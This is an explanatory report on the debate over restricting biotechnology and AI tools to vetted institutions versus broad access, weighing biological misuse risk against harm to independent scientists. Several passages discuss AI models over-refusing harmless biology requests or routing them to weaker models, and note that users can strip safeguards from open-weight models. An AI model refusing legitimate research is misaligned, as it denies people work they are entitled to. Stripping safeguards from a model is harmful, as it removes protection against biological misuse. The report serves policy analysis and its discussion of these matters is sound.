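# Concentrated or Broad Access to Biotechnology and AI: Effects on Independent Scientists and on Biological Risk

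## What is restricted, and what concentration means

Biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up the search for new medicines, but they can also help someone cause an epidemic. AI companies and governments have therefore begun to reserve the strongest tools for institutions they have vetted. Researchers and officials disagree on whether this lowers the danger and how much good science it prevents.

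On 9 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any paying customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos costs the same and has looser safeguards, but an organisation has to apply for it and pass a check. A biologist at an approved drug company who asks Mythos for help with a protein gets an answer from Anthropic's strongest public model. A biologist at a rented bench who asks Fable the same question may well get an answer from Claude Opus 5, an older and weaker model that receives the biology questions Fable's safeguards flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The two versions score almost alike on a general benchmark of scientific research tasks, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3%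 for Mythos, so the stronger safeguards mainly disadvantage people who work in biology and cybersecurity.

### Five things that can be restricted

A chatbot is only one of the things a biologist needs, and each of the others has its own gatekeepers.

*General-purpose models* are AI systems such as Claude or GPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. For researchers, they read the literature, write and repair analysis code, help plan experiments and run other software. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives an idea of how much they can help. The company gave Mythos 5.1, the previous version, a set of freely available protein design programs and asked for binders, proteins that stick tightly to a chosen target in the body. Designing a binder is the first step towards many medicines. Outside laboratories tested the designs, and nearly half worked across 12 targets, where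 10–15% is typical. The same model also made seven open-source biology programs run up to 2.5 times faster within days. This work takes specialist engineers weeks, and academic laboratories often cannot afford it. Anthropic reported these figures about its own product, though outside laboratories did the binding tests.

The developer of such a model usually runs it on its own computers, so it can refuse a request, pass it to a weaker model or ask who is making it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to build biological weapons. Such help is usually called uplift, which means how much more a person can do with the tool than without it.

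*Biological AI tools* are models that developers train on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Shape largely determines what a protein does, but for decades finding the shape of a single protein was a major undertaking, according to *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research* (Bever, 2026), written for the MDI Biological Laboratory in Maine. Scientists had to get cells to produce the protein in bulk, then purify and crystallize it before they could measure its shape. Now they can start from a predicted shape.

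A handful of companies build the leading general-purpose models, but biological tools are fairly cheap to develop. Halstead points out in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the developers of these tools are spread across many institutions and countries and have a strong habit of openness. Anyone can download, change and run most of the best tools. Models whose trained parameters anyone can download are called open-weight. Their developers have no oversight of what happens to them afterwards, and their safeguards are generally cheap and easy to remove.

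These tools are open to everyone, but so far not everyone can use them well. Halstead names scientific knowledge and programming skill as the barriers, and expected general-purpose models to supply both. In the binder experiment, a general-purpose model did this, using open design programs better than most people do. So a company that restricts its general-purpose model also restricts, in practice, who can get the most out of these free tools.

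*Biological data* means genetic sequences, protein structures, and records of what happens when a sequence changes. Researchers use it to look up what would otherwise take months to measure, and developers train models on it. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, a joint project of the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI and Google DeepMind, offers more than 260 million predicted structures to anybody. It includes a collection from viruses with pandemic potential, intended to support work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. A restriction on data can limit who may download it or which data developers may use to train models.

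*Synthetic DNA and equipment* turn a design into a physical thing. Researchers can send a sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post instead of building it by hand, and larger machines automate the experiments that follow. By Halstead's figures, the price of synthetic genes fell a thousandfold between 2000 and 2016. The restriction is synthesis screening, in which some suppliers, but not all, check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is.

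*Laboratories with dangerous pathogens* let researchers test a vaccine or drug against the live organism in sealed rooms with filtered air. Governments license and inspect many of these laboratories and decide which staff may enter. This is the oldest of the restrictions and did not arise because of AI.

Software and data can be copied at almost no cost, unlike DNA, machines and sealed rooms. A supplier can therefore withhold a physical product by refusing an order, but a developer that withdraws an open-weight model after a million downloads restricts access very little, because people can still use and share the copies they have.

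### Dual-use

All five are dual-use, which means useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. The blood-pressure drug captopril is a harmless example. It came out of research on a Brazilian pit viper whose venom makes a bitten animal's blood pressure collapse. Chemists worked out how the venom does this and made a pill that works on the same principle. To do so, they had to ask in detail how a poison works, and someone planning to poison people could ask the same question in the same words.

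A safeguard that screens only the wording of a request will therefore make some errors. Refusing a harmless request, or passing it to a weaker model, is called an over-refusal. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5, an earlier version, by about 85% to reduce such errors. It continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Toxicology includes questions about venoms, so the looser filter would still block the chemist looking for the next captopril. The alternative is verification, which bases access on a check of the user's identity, affiliation or project instead of the wording of the request.

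Dual-use is also a matter of degree. Halstead thinks most biological AI tools present limited risks, and the worry is about a small number that might help someone make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more often. But nobody has a clear test for identifying those tools. Regulators have used the computing power behind chatbots as a measure of their risk, but Halstead doubts it is a good indicator of how dangerous a biological tool is.

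### Three meanings of concentration

People who criticise or defend concentration can mean that few organisations own the tools, that few people may use them, or that few decide who may use them. These often occur together, but one can occur without the others, and it is easy to switch between these meanings in an argument without noticing.

Ownership of the AlphaFold database is concentrated in two organisations, but the database is used widely across molecular biology. Google DeepMind's *impact stories* report over three million users in more than 190 countries. Ownership of this kind of tool is also becoming less concentrated. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source protein atlas made with a different AI tool, ESMFold2. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, Randolph found that the break-up did not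 alarm scientists, since researchers outside the company were already continuing the work.

More people can also gain use of a model without any change in who owns it. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos-class models to a handful of organisations because it judged them so disruptive. Less than three months later, it put a version with safeguards on general sale, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The number of users jumped, but Anthropic still owned the model and chose which questions the public version would answer. The developer of a hosted model, meaning one that runs on the developer's computers, can also withdraw it from all users at once. Fable 5 became unavailable for a time before Anthropic restored it.

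The owner of a technology may not be the only one who decides who can use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a period in which Mythos 5 was under export controls and its customers could not use it; a set of American organisations regained access once the US government approved. For Mythos 5.1, the company built its access programme for life scientists together with the US government and at first opened it only to American organisations. During those weeks, a research institute in Nairobi or Lyon would have been excluded however careful, well funded or trustworthy it was. OpenAI likewise limits its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind, to organisations it finds eligible, but since September 2026 it has accepted them from anywhere in the world (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026).

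A company can widen access to its AI models and still control how that access is given out. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of AI should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced laboratories, and it offered 100,000 researchers free use of its best models. It received more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats, and said it would pick the first 10,000 by lottery. A lottery is a fair way to spread use, but OpenAI still sets its rules.

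Pathogen laboratories show the reverse pattern. Many universities, companies and agencies own one, but few people are allowed to work in them, and a single regulator may control the licences in a given country. Open-weight models are the least centrally controlled of these examples. One company may have trained a model, but nobody controls who uses it after release.

### Who is involved, and what counts as risk

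States pay for research, license laboratories and control exports, and some have run biological weapons programmes. AI companies own the leading general-purpose models and write most of the rules for their use. Large universities and drug firms have security, legal and biosafety offices, which make verification forms easy to fill in. Here, a small laboratory means a research organisation with few staff and none of those offices. Independent scientists work without the backing of a university, company or government laboratory, and many belong to community laboratories, where members share a bench and equipment. Malicious individuals and groups may pose as any of the others.

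The categories overlap. An employee of a vetted institution can turn malicious, and a careful independent scientist can look the same on paper as someone with something to hide.

To compare policies across all these people, we can use total biological risk, which is the expected harm per year from deliberate and accidental releases by all actors, after accounting for defences. "Expected" means weighted by probability. If an event that would kill a million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening this year, it adds 1,000 expected deaths, as many as an outbreak that is certain to happen and kills 1,000 people. Rare catastrophes can therefore outweigh frequent small accidents, and the total depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well.

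The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens adds to the total even if all its staff mean well. It also covers all actors, so a rule that stops a lone attacker but encourages a state to expand a secret programme may leave the world no safer. It counts the harm that remains after vaccines, treatments and early warning have had their effect, so a restriction can raise the total by slowing the people who build those defences. The total excludes other drawbacks of restriction, such as a delayed cancer drug, which anyone weighing a policy has to consider separately.

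### The three positions

Those who would limit powerful tools to vetted institutions argue that a single misuse could be catastrophic and that having fewer users makes misuse less likely. Supporters of broad access answer that nearly all users do useful work, that this work produces defences, and that leaving control to a few gatekeepers is itself dangerous. Supporters of graded access, also called managed or tiered access, would leave most tools open and check users more strictly for riskier tools.

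Much of the disagreement is about facts. Limits on access do little harm if a small laboratory loses an afternoon to an application form, but serious harm if it loses a line of research or if scientists in whole countries cannot apply. Screening users does a good deal to stop a lone attacker who needs a chatbot's help. It does much less if a man-made epidemic is more likely to come from a state programme, or from an accident at an institution that would easily pass the screening. It also won't stop anyone who can download an equally capable model. The hardest question is how concentrating tools and decisions in fewer hands affects the danger, since restrictions that keep a tool from a would-be attacker may also put more of it in the hands of a state, with less outside scrutiny.

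## The case for limiting powerful tools to vetted institutions

The case for restriction has five steps, some much better supported than others. Some tools could let a single person or small group cause mass harm. Among enough users, some will be malicious or careless. Nobody can undo a release. An epidemic spreads faster than people can build defences against it. The tools are therefore safer if fewer people have them, provided those people are accountable to somebody.

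### One small group, many deaths

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom considers this luck, since nobody chose the physics that makes the bombs hard to build.

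Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is in that condition now, because states cannot reliably prevent serious crimes by individuals, no world body can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

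Biology worries Bostrom more than a somewhat easier bomb would, because pathogens copy themselves. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

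In testimony to the US House of Representatives, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2021) estimated that no actors had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to get it in the near future. He expected this increase because perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates already had the laboratory skills and lacked only the knowledge of which virus would start a pandemic, which a single well-meant publication could supply (Esvelt, 2022, *Delay, Detect, Defend*). More people also gain the skills over time. By Esvelt's account, a typical advance from a leading laboratory comes within reach of undergraduates in about five years and of high-school students in 12 or 13.

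Esvelt's main concern was published research on viruses. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two ways AI could add to the risk. General-purpose models let more people do what experts already can, because they can explain a subject to a beginner, point out things the beginner did not know to ask about, and help when an experiment fails. Biological AI tools may let skilled people design pathogens more harmful than any found in nature. Some biologists think natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often, and a good enough design tool might get around it. Together, the two kinds of tool could let more people cause more severe harm.

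Restricting a general-purpose model to approved institutions keeps beginners away from existing dangers. Vetting offers less protection if a biological AI tool makes worse harms possible, because the people best able to exploit it already work in well-equipped laboratories, and many of them would pass the check.

In 2023 Sandbrink described these risks as still largely speculative, but they have become less so. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports tests showing that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. The ceiling on possible harm has also begun to rise. In a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange discussed AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The two kinds of tool are also being combined. Moulange told the news site Transformer, for its article *How worried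 should we be about AI biorisk?*, that people will soon send biology questions to AI agents, which will use specialist tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Anthropic's binder experiment already worked much like this.

### Malice among many users

Until now, most people able to cause an epidemic have had no wish to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the typical capable person as someone with a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to cause an epidemic but lack the skill or patience. Amodei fears that a strong general-purpose model will give such a person the skill, breaking the link between ability and restraint that has kept everyone fairly safe.

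Amodei also considers objections to this argument, and thinks the best one is that bad actors may not use what the models make possible. A biological attack takes months of careful work, may infect the attacker and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become widely possible. But he answers that the motive for such an attack "only has to materialize once", and that the risk becomes serious across millions of people and several years. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the restricted access that the argument recommends, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although he also writes that the filters cost the company money.

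Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. If the rate is exactly one in a million, and a million randomly chosen people get a tool that would let any of them succeed, the chance that at least one uses it for mass destruction is 63%. If only one in a hundred of the would-be attackers could succeed even with the tool, the chance of a successful attack drops to about 1%. The risk therefore depends heavily on how much the tool helps a beginner, which trials of uplift try to measure.

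Those who favour restriction focus on access rather than motives because reducing the number of people who want to cause mass death might help only a little. Esvelt calls these people "zealots". They want mass death itself, so they have no use for threats or bargains and do not fear punishment. Bostrom reckons that halving their number might cut the risk from powerful technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a technology would need one willing user or thousands to cause a catastrophe, and if one is enough, halving a large number would still leave far too many.

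### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning users add to the danger too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create a virus that could serve as a weapon. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details. The most optimistic researcher makes the decision for the whole group, though none of them wants to do harm.

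Suppose that *n* actors each decide independently whether to do something that is in fact harmful, and that each wrongly judges it worthwhile with probability *p*. One actor holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each actor has a 5% chance (*p*) of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 23% with five actors and about 92% with 50. The risk grows with the number of actors, even if none becomes more reckless, because the outcome depends on whoever is most mistaken, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

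The paper also models *p* by treating each actor's estimate of an act's value as the true value plus a random error. *p* is the chance that the error is large enough to make a harmful act look good. If the act is only mildly harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero, *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one of four actors misjudges it is about half. Mistakes are less likely with very harmful acts, since fewer people misjudge them.

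One deliberately silly remedy in the paper is to let only the tallest person decide. In the model, this does nearly as well as a sophisticated statistical correction, even though height has nothing to do with judgement. It works because the group has one chance of making the mistake instead of *n*. This supports concentrating access, because it means a gatekeeper need not be wiser than the people it shuts out. But the rule gives no protection if the tallest person is biased, and a majority vote does better in the same model.

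The formula holds only if the actors err independently and one act is enough to cause harm, and both conditions often fail. Scientists in one field read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 50 actors were always right or wrong together, the chance of a mistake would stay at 5%. One act is enough to publish a secret, but most attempts to make a weapon would fail. If one attempt in a hundred works, the 92% chance for 50 actors falls to about 2.5%.

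If each actor has a 5% chance of making the mistake, going from 500 actors to 100 achieves almost nothing, because the chance that at least one makes it is above 99% either way. Only a very short list of actors would help, and a university with thousands of researchers counts as one actor only if it decides as one. Malice, by contrast, is so rare that the risk grows roughly in line with the number of users, so halving the users roughly halves the risk. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a good argument for leaving a few dangerous decisions, such as whether to publish a particular genome, to a small group. Rare malice is the better argument for keeping a model away from the general public.

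### No way back, and a slow defence

Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." Open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, and users can also strip out their safeguards, as Sandbrink and *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) both point out. Starting with too many restrictions is therefore a less serious mistake than publishing too much, because a developer can loosen restrictions later but cannot take back what it has published. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate honest biologists. It loosened the blocks later.

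The argument is weaker for hosted models because the company can still withdraw them, though it cannot take back what users learned or made before then.

Restriction is also temporary, because secrets get out. In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, the American government bans nuclear physics, but students guess why their field has closed, spies carry the secret abroad and foreign scientists discover it for themselves. Esvelt, too, doubts that even classified information stays secret forever, so he presents restriction as a way to gain time.

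Esvelt estimates the harm that openness may do until then. Nature holds over a hundred viruses capable of causing a pandemic for every severe natural pandemic in a century, so any one of them has less than a 1% chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. If scientists publicly identify one of these viruses, and the chance that somebody deliberately releases it is then 1% a year, we should expect one deliberate release per century. On these figures, publication would kill a hundred people for every one it might save, even if it allowed health workers to prevent the natural outbreak perfectly. The ratio depends on the 1% a year, which Esvelt calls conservative but which is a judgement based on a few historical attackers.

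Time matters because defence is slow. Esvelt notes that the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected more than 26% of people within 100 days, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. An attacker could also start an outbreak in several airports at once, which does not happen naturally. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio calls biological risks inherently "offense-dominant" in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026).

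Esvelt's own work is an exception to that. He invented a type of gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a whole wild species, and told nobody until he was confident that defenders would have the advantage. A gene drive takes many generations to spread, leaves an obvious genetic trace and can be overwritten by a second one. Esvelt writes that he and his colleagues reported the outcome of the first laboratory experiment only because it confirmed that overwriting worked. He also believes that better protective masks, routine genetic monitoring for new outbreaks and germ-killing lights could eventually stop nearly all infections, for a small fraction of what countries spend on their armed forces. If he is right, defence is slow only for now, and the case for restriction should weaken as these defences come into use.

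### What institutions add

Safety depends on who has access to powerful tools as well as how many people do. The argument for institutions is that they have checks that a person working alone lacks. Moulange and colleagues note that many countries require an institution to review dual-use biological research and take extra precautions before the work starts. A regulator can also track a few large companies much more easily than academic groups and start-ups across the world. Scientists in institutions also have colleagues who may notice a strange order or a night-time experiment.

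Institutions are also easier to hold liable for misuse, because they have money and a legal address. Nearly all open-source licences free the developer from responsibility for misuse, according to Moulange and colleagues. Esvelt would make institutions liable for disclosures that lead to catastrophe, for example one with at least ten million deaths, even if someone else committed the misuse. He would also require them to insure against this liability, with a cap on the cover because no insurer could pay for a whole pandemic. He wants professional risk analysts to put a price on dangerous work before it begins.

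Bostrom's proposals include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, licences for do-it-yourself biology, and a few closely monitored DNA suppliers instead of synthesis machines for anyone who wants one. SecureBio wants a national standard that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Bostrom considers such screening a partial and perhaps temporary measure, but thinks it could make a real difference in the first years of a dangerous technology, while using it still requires a specialised laboratory. Once the ingredients are widely available, he thinks screening would not be enough. He sees no general protection at that point short of near-total surveillance and strong world government, and he grants that these could help despots.

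### Two objections

Institutions also do harm, and some of the people they trust are dangerous. Amodei himself mentions Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks and who would have passed almost any check. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse of biological AI tools to come first from well-resourced actors, such as state weapons programmes or people in existing research facilities. Supporters of restriction can answer that these dangers exist either way, and that broad access would add new ones without removing them. To reduce the risk from institutions, Esvelt recommends security reviews by outsiders, and would never let a funding agency judge its own proposals. The supporters' answer is fair as long as concentrating access doesn't change how institutions behave. If secrecy or rivalry makes them take greater risks, the existing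 dangers grow.

The other objection rests on a point made by Bostrom and colleagues, that the unilateralist's curse applies with "the sign reversed" when any one actor can block something useful, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If good projects need approval from an AI company, an export office, a DNA supplier, a biosafety committee and a funder, and each independently makes a wrongful refusal 5% of the time, about 23% of those projects are blocked. A lone developer that withholds a useful tool nobody else can supply is also acting unilaterally. Under the paper's principle of conformity, people should hold back from solitary vetoes as well as solitary releases and follow something closer to a group decision, which gives no special authority to a company that decides alone.

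Supporters of limits usually argue that access can be granted later if it was wrongly refused, but a tool can't be recalled once it is released. This is true of the tool, but refusing access can also do permanent harm if a patient dies waiting for a drug the tool could have helped develop.

Historical cases do not clearly support conformity either. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, and a forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites that admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority and so benefited from a push towards acting alone. Scientists now win prizes for originality and may need less of a push. There are famous cases on both sides. Daniel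 Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

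## The case for broad access

Supporters of broad access agree that nobody can take back a tool once people have copied it, but they would rather rely on many capable defenders than on a few gatekeepers who must never fail.

Many of them build the tools themselves. Rosetta Commons (2025) told an American standards agency that its scientists, from over 100 academic and private laboratories, develop or use software for predicting and designing proteins. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, founded it with former members of his laboratory. In June 2026 the consortium summarised opinion in the field in *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*. Many scientists think biological AI tools help biodefence more than they help attackers, because software that could alter a toxin can also help design an antitoxin, a diagnostic test or a drug. Nobody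 has measured whether they do, so this is the judgement of people who know the tools well and whose work depends on them. Some experts want strict limits on access, while others warn that badly designed safeguards would hurt scientists in poorly funded laboratories, who rely on free software to study disease.

### Outsiders as a check

Science corrects its mistakes only if people with no stake in a result can inspect the work and repeat it. In May 2024 the journal *Nature* published Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, but did not publish the program's code. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024). One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Other scientists could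 use only a website that allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, so they could not test one of the paper's central claims. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*.

According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature* replied that in such cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which outlines a program but cannot run on a computer. Wankowicz and colleagues thought turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and doubted that anyone could fully confirm the results even then.

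The reason for the restriction was unclear too. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief seemed to suggest it was biosecurity, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind never said so. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, DeepMind's head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, described balancing access for scientists with the parent company's wish to develop drugs commercially. Outsiders cannot easily tell a safety restriction from a commercial one, and a company may have both motives.

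DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. Scientists who wanted the trained parameters had to apply and wait two or three days for approval, according to *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024). Outside researchers have since found a weakness in the model. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes an experiment by Masters and colleagues, who altered the part of a protein where another molecule binds. AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the molecule in its original place, apparently because it relied on examples memorised in training. Anyone looking for a drug against a new virus needs to know this, since the training data may contain nothing similar to that virus.

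Only competent critics need access for this purpose, so the argument supports giving access to outside researchers more than releasing everything to everyone. Vetting becomes a problem if the company that owns the tool also chooses its critics. The same applies to claims that a model is dangerous, which usually rest on the developer's own tests. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff will have the deep access that safety research requires.

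### Scattered defenders

Nobody knows where the next outbreak will start, so the first laboratory to identify it may be one that no government would have chosen to look for it. Two episodes from early 2020 suggest that many laboratories should be free to act on what they find.

Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai finished sequencing the new coronavirus on 5 January and published the genome on an open website on 11 January, without official approval. The South China Morning Post reported that the authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification" the next day, without giving a specific reason, and that the genome helped researchers develop test kits. The drug company Moderna designed its vaccine within hours of the sequence becoming widely known and began making it five days later, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (Elton and Estep,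 2026).

It is uncertain whether the closure was a punishment. Zhang told TIME that it was normal for the authorities to check the laboratory, and denied that it had closed for long. But the Associated Press (2024) described a series of demotions and setbacks after the release, and in 2024 the centre that housed the laboratory evicted the team, citing renovation and safety. Zhang protested and regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*.

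The authorities would presumably have published the genome eventually, so the release saved an unknown amount of time. The unilateralist's curse also applies to this kind of act, since one team published information without permission. The release did good because the virus was already spreading, so the sequence was of little use to attackers and everyone developing a test or vaccine needed it. Esvelt's warning about publication concerns viruses not yet circulating among people, and Zhang's release provides little evidence about those.

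In Seattle, the infectious disease specialist Helen Chu was part of a study that collected nasal swabs from across the region to track influenza. Chu asked to test the swabs for the coronavirus, and all the relevant authorities refused, according to The Independent. They refused partly because the participants had not explicitly agreed to this use, according to a New York Times report in the Las Vegas Sun. On 25 February the group began testing anyway. It soon found the virus in a teenager who had not recently travelled, which meant the virus was spreading locally. Officials later learned it had already contributed to two deaths.

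The group told state health officials, who confirmed the case the next day. Federal agencies then told the group to stop testing, partly relented, and ordered it to stop again, according to The Week's *A Seattle lab uncovered Washington's coronavirus outbreak only after defying federal regulators*. The regulators had grounds to raise consent, which is a serious matter in medical research, but the study's own ethics board decided it would be unethical not to test the samples and report the results, according to the Giraffe Heroes Project's *Helen Chu*.

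Both scientists worked with institutions. Zhang's laboratory belonged to a centre at Fudan University, as The Hindu reported, and the University of Washington and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center were among the founders of the Seattle study, according to GeekWire. Both groups would have passed almost any check of their credentials. They ran into trouble because central authorities wanted to decide what a qualified laboratory could publish or test. The two cases are therefore good evidence for decentralised science, but they do little to support giving powerful tools to people outside institutions.

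Scattered researchers can also spread mistakes. Elton and Estep note that about half of COVID-19 patients in American hospitals in March 2020 received hydroxychloroquine, which turned out not to help. The drug had blocked the virus in the cells used in early tests, but does not block it in human lung cells. When more people look for treatments, they produce more false leads that others have to check.

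### The copies of AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a better test of what small groups gain, because it is a tool they wanted to use themselves. The start-up Chai Discovery released a similar model in September 2024, four months after DeepMind's paper. Boltz-1, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed in November. Its developers started from the description DeepMind had published with its paper. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) says the model reached AlphaFold 3's reported accuracy with about a quarter of the computing time. The developers released the code, parameters and data under a licence that allows commercial use. They had also trained it partly on some 270,000 structures from OpenFold, an earlier open project, which made Boltz-1 cheaper to develop.

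OpenFold's own copy took longer. A preview version appeared in October 2025, after the project had used about $17 million worth of donated computing, mostly to create training data. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium made those data public so that others could retrain the model or check how it was built.

The open models have nearly caught up with AlphaFold 3. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* (2026) ranks Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below it. In one comparison, AlphaFold 3 was well ahead at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which matters for treating infections. But people can build freely on the open models. *Blitz* (2026) describes a way to make both AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 run faster. Its developers will release their improved Boltz-2 to everyone but do not share their improved AlphaFold 3, because AlphaFold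 3's use is restricted.

One group that has benefited is the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative, the non-profit where Elton and Estep work. They tested how well 15 open tools predicted how strongly each of 853 antiviral compounds binds to a viral protein. Boltz-2 was among the best. The original AlphaFold 3 website allowed ten predictions a day, so that many compounds would have taken nearly three months, if the website had accepted them. Elton and Estep also retrained another tool on data they had cleaned, which raised the correlation between predicted and measured binding from 0.5 to 0.7, where 1 would be perfect.

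Drug companies have little reason to search for new uses of old medicines, because a competitor can usually sell the same medicine cheaply. That leaves much of the work to universities and non-profits. The results so far are computer predictions, a long way from a treatment, but the group that produced them is outside both universities and the drug industry and used tools others had made freely available.

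The people who built those tools were much better funded than independent scientists, with backing from MIT, investors or drug companies. Few independent scientists could have copied AlphaFold 3. The speed of the copying is also a problem for both sides of the debate. If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, withholding its code while publishing its method would have given defenders about four more months.

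### Resilience instead of denial

Restrictions may only gain time, which Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would use to build defences that do not depend on a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and favouring those that spread power.

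Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and within a day of scientists identifying the new virus's sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Within weeks, any modern medical facility should be able to make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester finds the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the pandemic is over in two months.

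This could work because the effects of partial defences multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others, and air filters halve that to two. If 60% of infected people then take precautions that stop them passing the virus on, the average falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out. With only the filters the average would be 2, and with only the precautions 1.6, so the outbreak would keep growing. The defences work equally well whether the virus came from an animal, an accident or an attacker. But these numbers are invented, and few buildings or people have the equipment that Buterin assumes in his story.

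Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar view by considering how restriction can fail. They call keeping powerful AI in few hands "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear weapons policy, and object that it relies on a single barrier. If somebody steals a model's parameters or finds a much cheaper way to train one, many people suddenly gain the ability they were supposed to be denied, and society has done little to prepare. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. Nuclear controls have lasted longer because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

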